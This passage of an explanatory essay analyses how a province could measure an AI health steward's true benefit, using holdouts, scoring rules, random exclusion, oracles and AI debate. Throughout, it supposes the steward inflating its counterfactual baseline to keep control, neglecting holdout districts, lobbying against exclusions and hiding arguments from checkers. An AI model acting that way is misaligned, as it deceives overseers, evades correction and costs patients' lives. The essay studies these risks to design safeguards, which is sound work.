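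METR believes these figures probably understate the speed-up. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once.

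Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 10% on six out of ten tasks and by 50% on the other four, and all ten would take equally long without it. The average saving is 26%. If developers withhold the four tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving is only 10%. The missing comparison group therefore biases the result against AI in this example.

Nobody knows how large this bias is in METR's trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. A deliberately generous allowance for missing tasks and developers raised the overall figure to about 20%. But that allowance assumed that the missing tasks resembled the ones on which AI had helped most in the trial, and AI might have sped up the missing tasks even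 more.

The same bias could affect estimates of a health steward's benefit. If the steward averted 120 deaths per 100,000 in half the districts and 40 in the others, and only the second group agreed to go without it, a comparison of those districts would put its benefit at 40 instead of the overall average of 80. METR's trial may also have a bias in the opposite direction, because its developers were used to AI. If they were out of practice at working without it, they would have been slower than if they had never used it.

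### Whether people lose their skills

Much of the evidence on lost skill in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including *adenomas*, which can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. After that, dates were randomly assigned to have the software on or off.

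| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

An evaluator who saw only the last two rows would credit the software with a gain of 2.9 percentage points. But even with the software on, the doctors did 3.1 points worse than in the first row. Both differences could be due to chance, whereas the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because doctors in the control groups had also been using it.

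The software may not have caused the fall in detection. The centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors might have missed more growths. He also questioned whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. The patients differed between the periods too, although the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers hard to reconcile with a real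 loss of skill.

A separate trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after, and the difference between before and after wasn't significant. The figures for the experienced doctors are still consistent with a lasting fall of up to about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss.

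Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that any loss of skill might fade once the software is gone. But Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half its colonoscopy rooms for three years and found no decline in the rooms without it. The Polish result may therefore be due more to those four centres than to AI.

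Experiments on simpler tasks have found a clearer effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic and reading exercises. Those who had AI and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. These experiments directly compare the removed-now and never-introduced counterfactuals. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that later performance without AI depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

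Losing AI doesn't always make people worse at their work. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 software developers. During the ban, experienced developers were about as productive as before, and less experienced ones produced more and better work. ChatGPT was only a few months old, so they hadn't had long to become dependent on it.

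All of these studies concern people who could once do the work or were still learning it. After fifteen years, the province's main problem might be that the old doctors had retired and nobody had trained replacements. No study here measures that loss, so the figure of 700 could be much too high or too low.

### Drawing a holdout by lot

The province could prevent some of this confusion by keeping a *holdout*, a comparison group of districts outside the steward's control. Before the steward starts, an independent estimator would group districts with similar death rates and choose holdouts at random from each group. Random selection prevents the steward or a minister from choosing the districts that would make the steward look best.

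The US Veterans Health Administration used a lottery of this kind to test colonoscopy software (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*). It gave the software to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others (GI & Hepatology News, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). The gain relative to the other facilities was about 4.9 percentage points.

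Because this random draw assigned the software by facility rather than by day, doctors in the comparison group weren't switching between working with and without it. Their results are a better guide to what would have happened if the agency had never introduced the software. The agency then used the findings to justify buying it for all its facilities, which ended the comparison. Dominitz has since asked whether the software might weaken doctors' own ability to find growths, but the agency no longer has a group without it to help answer this.

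The number of holdouts a province needs depends on how much its districts differ for other reasons. Suppose it has 50 districts of 100,000 people each, whose death rates would vary with a standard deviation of 60 even if the steward had no effect. With $h$ holdouts, the 95% margin of error on the steward's benefit is about

$$1.96 \times 60 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{h} + \frac{1}{50-h}}.$$

The last column of the table assumes that the steward really does avert 80 deaths per 100,000.

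| Holdout districts | Margin of error | Extra deaths a year in the holdouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±119 | 80 |
| 2 | ±85 | 160 |
| 5 | ±55 | 400 |
| 10 | ±42 | 800 |
| 25 | ±33 | 2,000 |

With five holdouts, an estimate of 80 would have a range of 25 to 135. That range would exclude the steward's claim of 200, but even with 25 holdouts the province couldn't reliably distinguish 80 from 100. Larger districts wouldn't narrow the range much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between districts. The province could narrow it more by comparing each district with its own past. If that halved the standard deviation, it would halve every margin in the table.

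### How the steward can affect its own holdouts

The steward's work may affect districts it doesn't run. If it vaccinates more people, fewer infections will reach the holdouts, and their death rate might fall from 480 to 450. The steward would then get credit for averting only 50 deaths per 100,000. If doctors divided their time between the steward's clinics and the holdouts and became less able to work alone, the holdouts' death rate might rise to 540. The credited benefit would then rise to 140. The province could limit both effects by choosing large, self-contained districts with their own staff.

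The steward could also neglect the holdouts. If it distributes medicines to the whole province and the holdouts get theirs late, 30 more people per 100,000 might die there, raising the benefit credited to the steward from 80 to 110. The neglect needn't be deliberate, because a system trained to reduce deaths in its own districts might give the others a low priority. To prevent this, the province could give the holdouts their own suppliers and a fixed budget per person.

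A benevolent steward might instead favour the holdouts, for instance by warning them about an epidemic. That would save lives but make the steward's benefit look smaller. The province shouldn't forbid such help, but it should record it so the estimator can allow for it.

### The objection to withholding a benefit

If the steward averts 80 deaths per 100,000 people each year, 400 more people would die each year in five holdouts with a total population of 500,000. The people who live there may never have agreed to this, and most of the people who benefit from comparing the holdouts with places under the steward's care live elsewhere.

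When the steward starts, however, nobody knows whether it will help. If it caused 20 extra deaths per 100,000, the holdouts would be safer, and comparing them with the other districts could help reveal the harm. This reason for keeping holdouts weakens as evidence of a benefit accumulates, so the province should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to close them. It shouldn't use the steward's baseline for that decision, because an inflated baseline would strengthen the case for closing the districts that could reveal the error. With a baseline of 600, for example, keeping five holdouts would appear to result in 1,000 avoidable deaths a year instead of 400.

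A holdout can also save more lives than it loses if it changes a larger decision. If the holdouts showed that the steward averted only about 80 deaths per 100,000, the province might choose the reformed human service, which would avert 100. If it switched early enough to avoid dependence, it could save up to 1,000 lives a year across its 50 districts. Five holdouts would give only weak evidence that the reformed service was better, but that could be enough to justify trying it.

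Asking districts to volunteer to go without the steward would answer the complaint about consent, but those with the most to gain from it would probably refuse, much as the developers in METR's study did. The province could compensate the districts that volunteered with better-funded human care. That would save lives there, but their death rate would no longer show how the old service would have performed.

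### Staggered introduction and short rotations

A *staggered introduction* gives every district the steward eventually, in random order. If ten districts joined each year, those still waiting would be the comparison group for four years, and in the fifth year everyone would have the steward. When the steward can't start everywhere at once, this causes no extra deaths, because some districts would have to wait anyway.

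When the steward can start in every district at once, a staggered rollout may lead to more deaths than a small permanent holdout. With 40, 30, 20 and then 10 districts waiting in successive years, the delay totals 100 district-years, or 8,000 additional deaths if the steward averts 80 per 100,000 people a year. Five permanent holdouts would lead to 2,000 additional deaths over the same five years. Staggering also provides no comparison after the last districts join, so it can't show whether the steward gets worse later.

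Another reply is to share the burden by having each district take a short turn without the steward. If five of the 50 districts went without it at a time, for a year each, every district would do so one year in ten. But a rotation measures what happens when the steward leaves, so once people depend on the steward, the result could be closer to 700 than to 480. A short turn may also miss slow effects, such as deaths that follow years of poor preventive care.

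Rotations do give people practice. In a letter responding to the Polish study and published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation without AI, and tracking doctors' performance separately with and without it. A province could do the same for whole districts and also keep a few permanent holdouts. If 480 people per 100,000 died in the permanent holdouts and 700 in the rotating districts, dependence on the steward would account for about 220 deaths per 100,000. A gap that widened each year would be a sign that leaving the steward was becoming harder.

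Permanent holdouts also need support, because five districts can't sustain the medical schools and specialist hospitals that 50 once did, and ambitious doctors may prefer to work elsewhere. If the holdouts' death rate rose to 520 as a result, the steward's credited benefit would rise to 120 without any improvement in its work. The province would have to pay to keep human medicine at the standard it would have reached without the steward. In return, it could score the steward's forecasts against real outcomes, and it would have a narrower range of plausible baselines than with fewer holdouts or none.

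A province that had closed its last holdout could create another by handing a district back to people, but it would have to wait for them to relearn the work before the comparison was usable. Suppose yearly deaths in a district of 100,000 fell in equal steps from 700 in the first year to 480 in the fifth. The district would have 950 more deaths over those five years than under the steward. If the province had kept the district as a holdout from the beginning, it would have had 400 more deaths than under the steward over any five years, and the province would have had a usable comparison every year.

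## Can scoring and random exclusion make honest estimates pay?

With five holdout districts, the province could estimate the steward's benefit only to within about 55 deaths per 100,000. The steward might know much more precisely how each district would fare if people ran it. The province could try to get at that knowledge by asking the steward to forecast death rates in districts it might not run, and paying it according to its accuracy. The case for such payments is mathematical and assumes a forecaster that maximises its expected payment, and no one has tried them on an AI steward.

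### How a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting what they believe. A common one is the quadratic rule, which deducts the square of the error. Suppose the steward thinks a district run by people is equally likely to have 440 or 520 deaths per 100,000, for an average of 480. If it forecasts 480, it will be off by 40 either way and lose 1,600 points. If it forecasts 600, it will be off by 160 or 80 and lose 16,000 points on average.

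In general, if the steward expects $\mu$ and reports $r$, its expected penalty is

$$(r-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome. The report doesn't affect $\sigma^2$, so the steward does best by reporting $\mu$. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that paying $5 for any forecast is also proper, because lying gains nothing, but gives no reason to be accurate. Under a *strictly proper* rule, such as the quadratic one, every other report does worse than the honest one.

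### Forecasts about things that never happen

The quadratic rule needs an observed outcome to score an estimate against. While the steward runs a district, nobody finds out how many people would have died there under human management, so the rule penalizes the steward no more for a baseline of 600 deaths than for one of 480.

One response is to score only the forecasts for the option the decision maker chooses. Robin Hanson suggested this in 1999 for *decision markets*, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the organisers cancel the bets on the rest. Chen and colleagues show how this can go wrong when a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.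 If she reports this, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because traders earn points only for improving a forecast and she didn't change the one for wind. If she reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she thinks is the worse option, and she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm first noticed this problem in 2010 and showed that no scoring rule can make it strictly best to be honest about every option if the decision maker simply follows the forecasts. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes it as a hard problem to use such markets for real decisions.

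The trader didn't care which kind of energy the company bought, but a steward that benefits from staying in charge has a further reason to mislead the province. A high baseline discourages the province from handing a district back to people, and handing one back is the test that would expose the deception.

### Excluding the steward at random

Chen and colleagues proved that strict honesty in a decision market requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. The decision maker can then divide each score by the probability of choosing that option, so that less likely choices count for more. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

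The province could do something similar. Each year the steward would submit a sealed forecast of the death rate each district would have if people ran it. An official draw would then exclude the steward from each district with probability $p$. People would run the excluded districts for the year, and for each one the province would deduct $k$ times the forecast's squared error from the steward's payment. The forecasts have to come before the draw, because a steward that already knew the result could forecast honestly for the excluded districts and inflate the baseline everywhere else.

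Random exclusion faces the same ethical objection as any holdout, and the steward may doubt that the province will go through with it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a commitment to sometimes choose a worse option is "possibly noncredible".

### The bias that remains

Chen and colleagues assume that the experts have no stake in the decision. Suppose instead that the steward gains $b$ for each unit of baseline it reports, where a unit is one death per 100,000. Its expected payoff for a district is then

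$$br - pk\left[(r-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2\right].$$

Each extra unit of baseline gains $b$, while the expected penalty rises faster the further the report is above $\mu$. The steward does best where the two balance:

$$b = 2pk(r-\mu), \quad\text{so}\quad r = \mu + \frac{b}{2pk}.$$

If $b$ and $k$ are both 1 and the chance of exclusion is 0.1, the steward reports 5 more than it believes. A steward that believes 480 reports 485, and its credited benefit is 85 instead of 80. Halving the chance of exclusion doubles the excess to 10. Even so, if the steward's belief is accurate, a baseline that is 5 too high is much more useful than an estimate with a margin of 55 either way.

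Dividing the penalty by $p$, as Chen and colleagues do with their scores, would reduce the excess to $b/(2k)$, or 0.5, no matter how rare exclusion is. But the steward would then face very large penalties for bad luck. The last column of the table shows the average penalty for an honest forecast in an excluded district if death rates vary unpredictably with a standard deviation of 60.

| Chance of exclusion | Best report, with $k$ = 1 | Credited benefit | Average penalty for honesty, if divided by $p$ |
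|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 482.5 | 82.5 | 18,000 |
| 0.10 | 485 | 85 | 36,000 |
| 0.05 | 490 | 90 | 72,000 |
| 0.01 | 530 | 130 | 360,000 |

The province could pay a fixed fee to cover the average penalty without changing the steward's incentives, but someone would still have to bear the risk. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme for decision markets that moves the organiser's risk to a third party.

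The province also has to be able to collect the penalty. FERC never recovered most of what it demanded from the bankrupt paper mills. If the steward's owner could lose at most 100 units in a district, raising the baseline from 480 to 600 would gain the owner 120 units but add at most 10 to the expected penalty, given a 0.1 chance of exclusion. The owner would then profit from overstating the baseline.

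If the province knew that the excess was 5, it could subtract 5 from every baseline. The steward would gain nothing by adding another 5, because the penalty would still depend on the number it reported. In the earlier budget example, discounting the steward's figures only made it exaggerate more, because exaggeration carried no penalty. The province could also offset the steward's stake in the decision directly. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes payments that compensate experts when a decision goes against their interests, so they have no reason to distort their forecasts.

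Both remedies require the province to know how much the steward gains from a high baseline. If it compensated for a stake of 1 when the true stake was 1.5, the excess would be 2.5. With no compensation, a stake of 24 would be enough to make the steward report 600.

The stake may not be a fixed amount per death either. Suppose the province will renew the steward's contract only if its credited benefit is at least 100. A steward that believes its benefit is 80 has to add 20 to the baseline, which raises its expected penalty by 40 (0.1 × 20²). It will exaggerate if renewal is worth more than 40 to it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses a related conflict in AI agents whose reports are scored for accuracy but also affect whether the agents may act on their own.

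### Paying for a recommendation instead

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a decision maker who won't choose at random and always follows the expert's recommendation. They prove that the decision maker can give the expert a strict incentive to recommend the best option and report how good it expects that option to be, but can't also reward honesty about other features of the outcome, such as how uncertain it is. An expert paid for predicting the exact outcome might recommend an option sure to end in disaster over a promising but unpredictable one. The payments that create the right incentive amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

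Shares in the province's health might pay the steward more when fewer people die. If it cared only about the shares, it would recommend the reformed human service whenever it expected that service to save more lives. This could lead the province to the right decision without any exclusions, but it wouldn't provide a baseline, which describes the option the province rejected. And if the steward valued staying in charge more than the shares, it would recommend itself anyway.

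### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use random scoring to address a different danger, that a very capable *oracle* (an AI system that only answers questions) could use its answers to manipulate people. In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores that answer against what happens. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle then has no incentive to influence the world in which people read the answer, because nothing there affects its reward.

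Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit, so a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if its predictions stayed hidden.

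The province needs a forecast of what would happen if the steward weren't in charge. To score it, the province would have to exclude the steward and keep the forecast from anyone who could act on it until the year was over. If the health ministry read a forecast of 600 deaths and sent extra nurses, the forecast would change the outcome used to score it.

Several of Armstrong and O'Rourke's conditions also apply to the steward. They note that an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works will give a useful answer only if someone really tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. Similarly, the steward must expect real exclusions. The scoring system must be safe from manipulation, so someone other than the steward has to count the deaths in excluded districts. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because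 the first might then predict a world shaped by the second. If excluded districts simply hired another AI steward, the first steward's forecasts would describe life under the second steward instead of under people.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes an oracle whose answers are hidden only in the model it uses for planning. A similar design might let the province avoid real exclusions, but the province would then have to trust a model of events that nobody observes.

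### When the forecaster can change the outcome

The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for the forecast's own influence, and they prove that the forecast with the best expected score is usually not honest.

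For example, suppose officials read a forecast of the chance that a district's hospitals will run out of beds. A forecast of 30% would be accurate, but raising or lowering the forecast by 10 percentage points moves the true chance by 2 points in the same direction. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing about 23%, although the true chance would then be about 29%. The lower forecast is less accurate, but it makes the outcome easier to predict, which improves the expected score by more than the error reduces it.

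Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 cases with five possible outcomes and found an average distance of 0.100 between the forecast probabilities and the true ones. When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a scoring rule can make this error as small as the decision maker likes, but it has to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this in general. Chan also found rules that discourage manipulation in a two-outcome model with audits (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, 2022).

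Sealing the forecasts would stop them from influencing anyone, but the steward could still neglect excluded districts, just as it could neglect holdouts. If it planned to raise their death rate from 480 to 510 by delivering medicines late, its best report would be 515. Its expected penalty would be the same as if it had delivered the medicines on time and reported 485, but its credited benefit would rise to 115. The province would find that the forecasts were only 5 too high on average and might take this as proof of honesty.

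A steward that had already reported 600 would have an even stronger reason to cause harm. With $k$ at 1, raising the death rate in an excluded district from 480 to 510 would cut its penalty from 14,400 to 8,100. Before scoring began, excluded districts would therefore need the same protection from neglect as holdouts.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests making two or more forecasters compete, so that one can gain only at another's expense. In equilibrium, the decision maker chooses the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. The result covers only influence through forecasts, so it wouldn't stop a steward from delaying medicines.

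### Effects over decades

Scoring rewards an honest forecast of whatever the exclusion measures. Once the province depended on the steward, a one-year exclusion would measure what happens when the steward leaves, so an honest steward would forecast 700 deaths per 100,000, not 480.

Before the steward starts, the province could collect sealed forecasts of what would happen over the next 20 years if people stayed in charge, then draw permanent holdouts. But distant penalties deter less. If the steward's owner discounts future money by 5% a year, a penalty due in 20 years counts for only 38% as much as one due today. If the reward for a high baseline comes immediately, the excess rises from 5 to about 13. If the owner also sees only a 50% chance that anyone will still be enforcing the contract, it rises to about 27. A steward could forecast the early years honestly and predict that human care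 would deteriorate only in the later years, when the penalty matters least.

### Who feels the penalty, and who can impose it

A fine might mean nothing to the AI system, but it could influence the company that owns it. Developers could also use the score to train the steward. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers already train language models with the logarithmic scoring rule, which is strictly proper. But five excluded districts a year would supply very few training examples. Developers could add thousands of forecasting questions with known answers, but a system might learn to answer those accurately and still inflate the estimates that determine whether it stays in charge.

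Scoring also rewards the steward for reporting what it believes, even if that belief is wrong. If training had left it expecting 600 deaths, it would report 605. The province would have a chance to notice, because with five exclusions the average of the observed death rates would have a standard error of about 27, small enough to reveal an error of 125 but not one of 5.

The excess depends on how likely the steward thinks exclusion is, not on the official figure. Suppose the province promises to exclude it from one district in ten, but the steward expects ministers to cancel nine out of ten exclusions because residents will object. The steward then puts the chance of exclusion at 0.01, and the excess is 50 instead of 5. The steward could also lobby ministers to exempt the districts whose baselines it had inflated most. If it ran the ambulances and pharmacies and nobody else could, the chance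 of exclusion would be zero and the penalty would not limit the baseline. The province would have to keep enough doctors, managers and supplies to run any district that was drawn, and have a body outside the steward's control conduct the draw and enforce the result.

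## Can rival AI systems expose an inflated baseline?

Penalties for bad forecasts work only if the province can exclude the steward from some districts. A *rival estimator*, an AI system assigned to challenge the steward's baseline, could help without such exclusions. It would look for weak points in the estimate and explain them to people who might not find them on their own.

No institution of this kind exists, but two lines of research suggest how one could work. In *AI debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. In *adversarial collaboration*, scientists who disagree design a test together and say in advance what each result would mean.

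### A contest in five steps

1. An independent body freezes one set of records, gives both systems the same copy and holds some cases back.
2. Each system submits a baseline, the program that produced it and predictions for the cases held back. Neither sees the other's submission until both are in.
3. Each system names the assumption that accounts for most of the gap between the two baselines.
4. The systems say what they expect new data to show about that assumption, and the independent body then collects the data.
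5. A judge reports a range for the baseline and gives a reason for each end.

Suppose the steward submits a baseline of 600 deaths per 100,000 and the rival submits 460. The independent body has withheld the current death rates in three of the eight neighbouring provinces, and both programs predict them to within 3%. This does little to show which baseline is right. Both programs attribute the neighbours' falling death rates to less smoking and the new heart drug, but they disagree about whether either change would have reached this province under the old service, which nobody can check.

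The independent body looks for the source of the gap by replacing the assumptions in the steward's program with the rival's, one at a time.

| Assumption taken from the rival | Baseline |
|---|---|
| None (the steward's submission) | 600 |
| The old service would have bought the heart drug | 510 |
| Smoking would have fallen as it did next door | 480 |
| The neighbours with the fastest-falling death rates are the best comparison | 460 |

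Both systems name the heart drug, which accounts for 90 of the 140 disputed deaths. The steward argues that the old service was always slow to buy new drugs. Neither system has read the service's purchase ledgers, which are in an archive. Before anyone opens them, the steward predicts that the service typically bought drugs at least eight years after its neighbours, and the rival predicts a delay of under two years. The ledgers show an average delay of 14 months across 12 comparable drugs. With a similar delay, the old service would have been using the heart drug for years by now.

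The steward's baseline falls to 510, and the judge reports a range of 460 to 510. That puts the credited benefit between 60 and 110 deaths averted per 100,000, which rules out the steward's claim of 200. The province still can't tell from this range whether to prefer the reformed human service that would avert 100. The ledgers also record only what the old service usually did, and this drug might have been an exception.

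Some experimental evidence supports working through a disagreement in this way. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers resolved their differences step by step. With the weakest AI judge, the stepwise procedure did 6.3% better on average than debate, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from a single pair of advisers. According to the paper, the procedure helped the weakest judge because a weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreed line of reasoning than to choose between two sophisticated arguments.

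### When opposed interests bring out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties helps the decision maker they are trying to persuade, assuming the information they supply is verifiable. A decision maker who understands the subject and the parties' interests, and is suspicious when they withhold information, may not need competition. For one who lacks that knowledge or suspicion, competition isn't generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for either.

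In the example of the hidden study, a steward whose study showed no benefit could stay silent and get credit for averting 79 deaths per 100,000, because the province didn't know whether a study existed. If a rival has the same study and wants the credited benefit to be low, it will publish any result lower than the province would otherwise assume, and the steward will publish any result that is higher. The province gets the study either way and doesn't have to work out what silence means.

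The rival can only publish what it has, though, and that wouldn't include simulations the steward ran privately.

Opposed interests can also lead to a more thorough search. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, compared one investigator who covers both sides of a question with two who each argue for one side. They considered cases where rewards depend on the decision because nobody can observe effort directly. The trouble with a single investigator is that evidence for one side can cancel out evidence for the other.

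In a simplified version, the province has a provisional baseline and pays an analyst 10 if new evidence leads it to change that baseline. The analyst can search for reasons to raise the baseline, reasons to lower it, or both, and each search succeeds half the time. If both succeed, the baseline stays the same. The analyst earns 5 on average from one search. Making both searches also earns 5 on average, because exactly one of them succeeds half the time, so the analyst has no reason to make the second. If the province instead hires an analyst for each side and pays 10 to whichever one changes the baseline, each earns 2.5 on average by searching and nothing by not searching.

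This argument applies only partly to AI systems. Developers can tell a system to search in both directions without paying it, although one trained on the results of past contests might learn the same reluctance as the analyst.

Parties can often falsify evidence too, though doing so takes resources. For this situation, *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) recommends consulting agents with opposed interests in public, one after the other. In its model, no other arrangement is efficient, minimal and robust to collusion all at once. The submissions in step 2 are sealed to stop the rival from copying the steward, but the province could still hold a public exchange after opening them.

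### Arguments too long to check

A steward's baseline might depend on a calculation that no person could read in full. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way for people to judge such a calculation without reading all of it. Suppose it has about a million steps. The rival says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and after 20 rounds the two systems are arguing about a single step that a clerk can check, such as whether the register dates a particular death to March or April. Irving and colleagues proved, in an idealised setting, that a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder problems this way than it could solve alone. The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits.

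The proof assumed that an honest debater could carry out an unrealistic amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest debater needs far less. But debaters then have to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge, which loses much of the advantage of examining only one step.

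Zooming in has another weakness, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into pieces that are too hard for anyone to check. For example, fast tests can reveal whether a very large number is prime, but there is no known fast way to find the factors of one that isn't. A debater could claim that a non-prime number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ranges, and assert that no range contains a factor. Its opponent would know that some range did but couldn't say which. Similarly, a steward could divide its baseline into thousands of estimates by district, age and cause of death. The rival's own calculation might show that the total was too high without revealing which estimate was wrong.

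*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of debate in which the rival doesn't have to find the flaw. The steward, as the *prover*, splits its claim into a few smaller claims. The rival, as the *estimator*, gives a probability that each one is true. The steward then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. The steward scores points in proportion to the rival's error, but only if the steward got the direction right.

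Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither system knows which. The rival gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the steward picks is probably true, so the rival's probability is off by only 0.1. If the steward splits that claim into ten and hides a flaw again, the error shrinks to 0.01. The steward therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw it can't find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can compete with the prover on average using comparable computation. But the computation required rises steeply with the number of claims in each split. With ten claims, their bound includes a factor of $2^{30}$, or about a billion, so the method suits arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

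An honest prover can win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without changing the majority. But if a conclusion needs all of 50 claims to be true, a 2% doubt about each could mean that one of them is certainly false. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so an honest steward with a long chain of sound assumptions could lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error. They also had to correct their main theorem because an earlier version defined stability wrongly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops the theory of stability further.

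The greater difficulty for the province is that the theorem treats the person's final judgment as the truth, and the argument may end on a question nobody can check. A clerk can look up the date of a death, but not whether a health minister would have approved the heart drug.

### What experiments on debate have found

Experimenters often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. A steward that presents its baseline unopposed is much like this adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

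Two experiments found that debate helped human judges and consultancy didn't. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about Covid-19. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, and also tested AI judges. Their debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

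| Judges and topic | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Covid-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, Covid-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

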